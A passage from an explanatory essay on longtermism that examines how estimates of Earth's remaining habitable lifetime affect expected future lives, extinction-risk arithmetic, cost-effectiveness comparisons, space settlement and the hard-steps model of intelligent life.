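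At about 11 billion lives per century, a million years gives roughly 10^14 lives. Greaves and colleagues got the same total from a 0.1% chance of a billion years, which also averages one million years. A new date for the end of land plants would change their calculation, but not the one that starts from a million years.

Greaves and MacAskill's table takes six futures from Newberry's report. "Digital" means that most of the people are conscious minds running on computers.

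| Future | Centuries | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, digital | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, digital | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, digital | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

The population estimates depend mostly on energy. The Sun puts out about two billion times as much power as Earth receives, so Newberry multiplies Earth's ten billion people by two billion to get 2 × 10^19 for the Solar System. For digital minds, Newberry assumes that 1% of the available sunlight goes to running them and that each uses about as much power as a human brain. Newberry also includes a row for an Earth-bound future, which Greaves and MacAskill leave out. It assumes a duration of up to 100 million years, based on the time between mass extinctions, and gives 10^16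 lives, the same as Bostrom's total.

Newberry's figure for the Milky Way appears to be a mistake. The stated method is to multiply the Solar System's population by the number of stars, which is at least 100 billion. That gives about 10^30 lives per century, but the text and both tables have 10^25. By this method, the Milky Way total of 10^36 is about 100,000 times too low. Correcting it would not change the argument, because the larger futures are already far larger than the Earth-bound one.

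The largest possible future dominates an expected value because possible futures differ by many more powers of ten in their numbers of lives than in the probabilities most people give them. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way contributes 10^32 lives to the expected total. An Earth-bound humanity certain to last the full billion years, with ten billion people in each century, would contribute only 10^17. Doubling Earth's habitable lifetime for humans would then raise the total by about one part in 10^15. The two futures would contribute equally if the chance of settling the galaxy were as low as 10^−19.

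Assumptions about population can affect the expected number of future people more than the date when Earth becomes uninhabitable, even if humans never leave Earth. Greaves and MacAskill compare a future with ten billion people per century for one million years to one with a trillion per century for 100 million years. The second future has 10,000 times as many people, so giving it a probability of just 1% multiplies the expected total by about 100. Its 100 million years are also well within Earth's habitable lifetime for humans on any estimate made since 1992.

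Greaves and MacAskill think that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10^24. But they recognise that such a total rests on small probabilities of speculative futures, so they repeat their argument with 10^18 and 10^14. The 10^14 figure, their "restricted" estimate, assumes no chance of space settlement or digital minds. Greaves and colleagues use the billion-year figure for the same purpose, to argue that the future is enormous even if one rejects every scenario beyond Earth.

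The case for longtermism is also weakest on the restricted estimate. The table shows what Greaves and MacAskill's examples would achieve if only 10^14 lives were at stake.

| Spending | Lives saved per $100 | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria bednets | 0.025 | $4,000 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | $3.3 million |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | $5,000 |
| Making advanced AI safe | 100 | $1 |

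Greaves and colleagues' paper estimated that asteroid work cost $400 per life, with the same 10^14 lives at stake. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate is about 8,000 times higher, a larger gap than any plausible revision of Earth's habitable lifetime could offset. The estimates differ because of their assumptions about asteroids. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance that an asteroid at least 10 km wide hits Earth in the next century at one in 150 million. They assume that such an impact has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that a warning would cut that chance by a twentieth.

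AI safety is so much more cost-effective than bednets that the date hardly affects this comparison either. Even with a tenth as many future lives, AI safety would cost $10 per life. But the inputs to this estimate are the least certain of all. Greaves and MacAskill assume that there is a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and that $1 billion would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists for estimates of this kind.

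Pandemic prevention is the only case where the newer dates could change the ranking. If the 10^14 lives came from a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for one billion years, raising that to about 1.4 billion years would put pandemic prevention ahead of bednets. Most recent estimates of how long land plants will survive are longer than that. The ranking would still be fragile, because the estimates of pandemic risk that Greaves and MacAskill draw on range from one in 600,000 to one in 50 per century. A newer version of their paper appeared as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad.

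## Whether the limit binds: earlier extinction, engineering and space settlement

The end of land plants caps an Earth-bound human future only if people are still alive when it happens. Heat, lack of oxygen or a catastrophe they cause themselves could kill them off sooner, and with enough technology they could outlast the plants or leave Earth.

### Heat and oxygen

In about 250 million years the continents will merge into a supercontinent, Pangea Ultima. Farnsworth and colleagues simulated its climate in *Climate extremes likely to drive land mammal extinction during next supercontinent assembly* (2023) and concluded that it would probably cause a mass extinction of mammals. The Sun will be about 2.5% brighter, much of the land will lie in the tropics and far from the sea, and volcanoes could raise CO2 to as much as 816 ppm. According to the University of Bristol's *New research reveals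 extreme heat likely to wipe out humans and mammals*, temperatures of 40 to 50 °C would be widespread, with air too humid for sweat to cool the body. Only 8 to 16% of the land would suit mammals.

If the total land area stayed the same, that would still be 12 to 24 million square kilometres; Russia covers 17 million. People can also cool their homes and grow food indoors, so this is a limit for wild mammals more than for a technological civilisation. The outcome also depends heavily on volcanic emissions. If they stay at today's rate, carbon-cycle models project that CO2 will fall over the same period. Scimex's *If climate change doesn't get us, the supercontinent will* reports that the researchers call the predictions uncertain. Even if 250 million years were a firm limit for humans, the asteroid system that Greaves and colleagues estimated would cost $400 per life would cost $1,600 per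 life, which is still less than bednets.

Oxygen could run out later, in about a billion years. Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, simulated the carbon, oxygen, phosphorus and sulphur cycles from 600 million years ago to the present about 400,000 times, with random settings. They kept the 4,787 runs that ended with roughly today's air, temperature and seawater and continued them into the future. On average, oxygen stays above 10% of its present level for 1.05 billion years and above 1% for 1.08 billion, give or take about 0.15 billion.

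The two dates are close together because the collapse is sudden. As the surface warms and CO2 runs short, photosynthesis makes less oxygen, while material from Earth's interior keeps consuming it. Eventually oxygen drops to less than a millionth of today's level and methane builds up. People would suffocate before either date, since even the summit of Everest has about a third of the oxygen at sea level.

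This limit falls well before the newest dates for the end of land plants, but it relies on older assumptions. According to Graham and colleagues, Ozaki and Reinhard used Te values of 8 to 22 K, well below most recent estimates. Ozaki and Reinhard's climate model also belongs to the family that Haqq-Misra and Wolf suspect of exaggerating future warming. Because CO2 starvation helps to drive the collapse, oxygen would presumably last longer under the newer assumptions, though it is unclear how much longer.

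### Risk per century

Humanity may die out long before Earth becomes uninhabitable. If it has the same probability r of dying out in each century it reaches, its expected future is (1 − r)/r centuries. *The expected value of the long-term future* (Sittler 2018) gives the example of a 1% risk, for which the expected future is 99 centuries, with half of that total coming from the next 69. The chance of lasting a billion years would be about one in 10^43,648, so the Sun's limit on Earth's habitability would have almost no effect on the expected future.

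If Earth also becomes uninhabitable for humans after T centuries, the formula becomes:

expected centuries = ((1 − r) / r) × (1 − (1 − r)^T)

The table compares a limit of one billion years with 1.86 billion, the longest lifetime for land plants in the 2024 carbon-cycle model.

| Risk per century | Chance of lasting a billion years | Expected future, limit of 1 billion years | Expected future, limit of 1.86 billion years | Increase |
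|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | effectively zero | 9,900 years | 9,900 years | none |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.005% | 100 million years | 100 million years | under 0.01% |
| 7 in 10 million | 0.1% | 145 million years | 145 million years | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 37% | 632 million years | 844 million years | 34% |
| 1 in 100 million | 90% | 952 million years | 1.7 billion years | 78% |

The third row matches the 0.1% chance of survival that Greaves and colleagues assumed. If the risk is constant, even that chance requires a total risk below their own figure for asteroids alone, which is one in a million per century. If nobody ever reduced the asteroid risk, humanity's chance of lasting a billion years would be at most 0.005%. Moving the date from 1 to 1.86 billion years makes almost no difference in that row, because humanity is already extinct by the earlier date in nearly every future. The date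 starts to matter when the risk is about one in 10 million per century.

Thorstad (2023) turns this arithmetic into an objection in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Bostrom valued a cut in extinction risk of one in 100 million at 100 million lives. That cut applies to the cumulative risk over ten million centuries. For humanity to have at least a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, a constant per-century risk would have to be below about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many longtermists put the risk in this century at 15 to 20%, so it would have to fall about 100,000-fold and stay that low. People alive now can affect the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few, but have little control over the millions after that.

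Thorstad recalculates the number of future lives with these risks included. Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 lives falls to 10^11 at a risk of 1% per century, and to four billion at 20%. The same correction makes the asteroid system less cost-effective. At a constant 1% risk, surviving this century adds about 100 more centuries on average, or 10^12 lives. Lowering the risk by one in two million then saves 500,000 lives for $20 billion, or $40,000 each. The system is as cost-effective as bednets only if the risk in later centuries is 0.1% per century or less.

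Arguing that humanity is in great danger can weaken the case for protecting it. Sittler, following work by Ord, shows that if later centuries are as dangerous as this one, halving this century's risk adds half a century to the expected future, whatever the level of risk. Halving a higher risk removes more of it, but the future it protects is also expected to be shorter, and the two effects cancel.

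Humanity could also dwindle without any catastrophe. Thorstad cites a projection by Geruso and Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. At that rate, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, about as many as Greaves and colleagues assume for three centuries. This objection is weaker than the one about risk because it assumes that a present trend will continue for many centuries, and a lasting return to two or more births per woman would overturn it.

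### If the risk falls

Longtermists usually reply that humanity is in a temporary "time of perils", after which the risk drops to a very low level. Sittler considers a case where the risk is 10% per century for a thousand years and 0.1% per century from then on. Halving this century's risk then adds nearly 20 centuries to humanity's expected future, compared with half a century if the risk stayed constant. Even the later risk of 0.1% per century is about 10,000 times too high for the Sun to matter much.

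Whether the risk of extinction could fall far enough depends on where it comes from. If a few causes such as war and pandemics account for most of it, humanity would probably have dealt with them if it had survived for 100,000 years, and its future risk would be low. But if each new technology brings a new risk of disaster, past survival is weaker evidence that future risk is low. Sittler notes that 500 technologies with a 1% risk each would leave less than a 1% chance of surviving them all. Tarsney adds that most of the threats that worry people today were unimaginable a hundred years ago, so new threats might replace the ones we solve.

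Low-risk futures can dominate the expected value, however, even for someone who doubts that the risk will fall. Suppose someone gives a 99% chance that the risk will stay at 1% per century and a 1% chance that it will be one in 100 million. The high-risk case adds 98 centuries to the expected future and the low-risk case adds about 95,000. Moving Earth's limit for humans from 1 to 1.86 billion years then raises the total by 78%, the same percentage as if the low risk were certain.

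The dispute therefore depends on how probable the safe futures are. Sittler quotes Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who wrote an early defence of longtermism, as saying it would be overconfident to give humanity less than a 1% chance of lasting a billion years. Sittler answers that lasting that long means surviving ten million centuries, which makes a very low probability look reasonable. But this argument is misleading if the centuries are not independent. Someone unsure of the underlying risk should expect later centuries to be safer if humanity has survived the earlier ones. Beckstead's 1% is still a guess, as he acknowledges.

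In Tarsney's model, "exogenous nullifying events" cancel the benefit of preventing extinction. They include catastrophes and anything that would have produced a civilisation anyway, such as the evolution of another intelligent species on Earth or the arrival of one from elsewhere. With cautious inputs, preventing extinction beats public health for an Earth-bound humanity only if such events happen less than about once every 83 million years. With more generous inputs, which make each $1 million 5,000 times as effective and the future 100 times as valuable per year, preventing extinction beats public health even if such events happen at a rate of 0.6% a year, which is about a 45% chance per century.

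When Tarsney allows for uncertainty about all these numbers, the conclusion that preventing extinction is the better option becomes more robust. But on some plausible views of the world, that conclusion depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, and he thinks it reasonable to worry about relying on those.

### Keeping Earth habitable

A civilisation that survived for hundreds of millions of years would have a long time to prepare for a brighter Sun. Haqq-Misra and Wolf mention four options: putting reflective particles in the stratosphere, building sunshades in space, moving Earth to a wider orbit and reducing the Sun's mass. They discuss these options in only one paragraph, but the scale of each can be estimated with simple arithmetic.

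To keep sunlight at today's level, a sunshade would have to block about 8% of it a billion years from now and 17% in two billion years. Earth's disc covers 128 million square kilometres, so blocking 8% would take a shade of at least 11 million square kilometres, slightly larger than Canada. Particles in the stratosphere could block as much sunlight, but they fall out within a few years, so people would have to replace them indefinitely. Researchers have studied both methods mainly as ways to offset present-day global warming, which would require far less dimming.

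Blocking the extra sunlight would also slow the loss of CO2. Oxygen would probably last too, since Ozaki and Reinhard found no long-term decline when they held the Sun's brightness constant.

Moving Earth outward would have the same effect. Sunlight weakens with the square of distance, so Earth would need an orbit about 4.5% wider in a billion years, an average move of seven metres a year. In 2001 Korycansky, Laughlin and Adams proposed doing this with a large asteroid or comet that would repeatedly pass close to Earth, transferring orbital energy from Jupiter to Earth. The method needs little force at any one time, but a steering error could send the object into Earth.

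The most ambitious option is to remove mass from the Sun, which would make it burn more slowly. A Sun-like star's brightness rises with roughly the fourth power of its mass, so cancelling a billion years of brightening would mean removing one or two percent of the Sun's mass, or several thousand times the mass of Earth. Like moving Earth, this has been studied only in theoretical calculations.

A sunshade looks the most practical of the four, because people could build it gradually and repair it. But they would have to maintain it for longer than complex animals have existed, and if they stopped, the full warming would return. A society able to maintain it that long would already have a very low risk of extinction per century.

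### Leaving Earth

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord estimates that humanity could last at least a thousand times as long as Earth's remaining billion years by moving to younger or longer-lived stars. Tarsney finds it implausible that a civilisation could survive for 500 million years and then die out because it had neglected to settle Mars or the moons of Jupiter and Saturn.

Speed would not be the main obstacle. The Voyager 1 probe is leaving the Solar System at about 0.006% of the speed of light, fast enough to cover the distance to the nearest star in about 75,000 years. That would be a very long trip for a crew, but it is short compared with a billion years. Tarsney assumes travel at 10% of the speed of light and cites a plan to send tiny probes at 20%. At such speeds, collisions with gas and dust become a serious danger, especially for larger ships.

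In Tarsney's model, space settlement raises the acceptable rate of nullifying events about 10,000-fold, to 0.0135% a year, or 1.3% per century. He assumes people start settling other stars in a thousand years and that each star supports the equivalent of 300 million happy lives. Thorstad points out that settlers would probably stop to develop each new world before moving on. If that takes a thousand years per star, the acceptable risk falls to about 0.15% per century.

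Most of the benefit comes from settling other worlds, and it arrives long before the Sun becomes a problem. With one nullifying event every 100,000 years on average, 99% of the value in Tarsney's model arrives within about a million years. Settlement could also reduce the risk, because a disaster on one world would leave the others unharmed. These settlements, which Sittler calls "risk-independent islands", would protect humanity well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Tarsney doubts that they would help much against engineered diseases or hostile AI, which he considers the greater dangers.

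The science writer Adam Becker thinks none of this is likely to happen. *What do we owe the future, really?* (2026) reproduces a passage from his book *More Everything Forever* in which he argues that the Solar System has no good place for people to live permanently and that other stars are too far away. He also thinks copying human minds into computers is probably impossible. He finds conscious AI somewhat more likely, though sending it into space would bring its own problems.

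Becker is right that there is little practical evidence for space settlement. No crew has lived in a sealed habitat without outside supplies for close to a lifetime. Haqq-Misra and Wolf cite a 2025 experiment that grew green algae under Mars-like air, but this is far from a self-sufficient town. Becker's case is strongest for the next few centuries and harder to extend to a billion years, over which people could change both their technology and their bodies.

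### Wild animals and successor species

Earth's unaided habitable lifetime matters most if humans die out. With no one to build sunshades, the physical limits would apply directly to wild animals. Most land mammals would have perhaps 250 million years, and nearly all other animals would last until the plants or the oxygen ran out. Tarsney leaves wild animals out by assuming that their total welfare would be the same with or without people. For anyone who counts their welfare, a later end to habitability adds hundreds of millions of years of animal life, which makes the future better if those lives are good on balance and worse if they contain more suffering than happiness.

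The date when Earth becomes uninhabitable also affects whether another intelligent species could replace humans. Suppose the average wait for one is 66 million years, the time since the last mass extinction, and the chance is the same every year. The probability that none appears within a billion years is then about 3 in 10 million. Within 250 million years it is 2.3%, so even the supercontinent would probably come too late to prevent a successor. On this assumption, replacements alone would be frequent enough for public health to have the higher expected value in Tarsney's cautious Earth-bound case.

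But the wait could be far longer. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligent life might need several "hard steps", evolutionary changes so unlikely that each would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all n steps happen in time, they tend to spread out evenly, and the last one comes on average after n/(n + 1) of the habitable period. If humans were the last step on Earth, then:

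n = past time ÷ time left

Liquid water appeared about 4.4 billion years ago. If complex life has one billion years left, n, the estimated number of hard steps, is 4.4, which is why earlier researchers estimated four or five. Graham and colleagues' longest estimate of the remaining lifetime of land plants, 1.86 billion years, lowers n to about 2.4. They suggest that intelligent life may therefore be more common than the earlier researchers thought, but caution that even one hard step could be improbable enough to make intelligent life extremely rare.

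The estimate is also weak because it rests on a single planet. With the longer lifetime, humans appeared about 70% of the way through Earth's habitable period. If there were five hard steps, humans would still appear at least this early about 17% of the time, so the longer lifetime does little to rule out five steps.

Complex cells and animals with brains would probably outlive humanity, so a successor species would only need to evolve human-like intelligence from there. If that step is hard, a successor is unlikely whenever Earth's habitability ends, but the chance is roughly proportional to the time left, so it would nearly double if that time were 1.86 billion years rather than 1 billion. If the step is easy, a successor is almost certain with either amount of time.

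Zhu and colleagues note that several researchers, including Mills and colleagues in 2025, have questioned the hard-steps model. One reason to doubt the model is that it treats Earth as equally ready for each step throughout its history. Ozaki and Reinhard point out that oxygen was far below today's level for most of that time and reached it only after land plants evolved. If large, active animals had to wait for oxygen, their late arrival is weak evidence of how improbable they were, or of how long a successor would take to evolve on a planet that already has oxygen.
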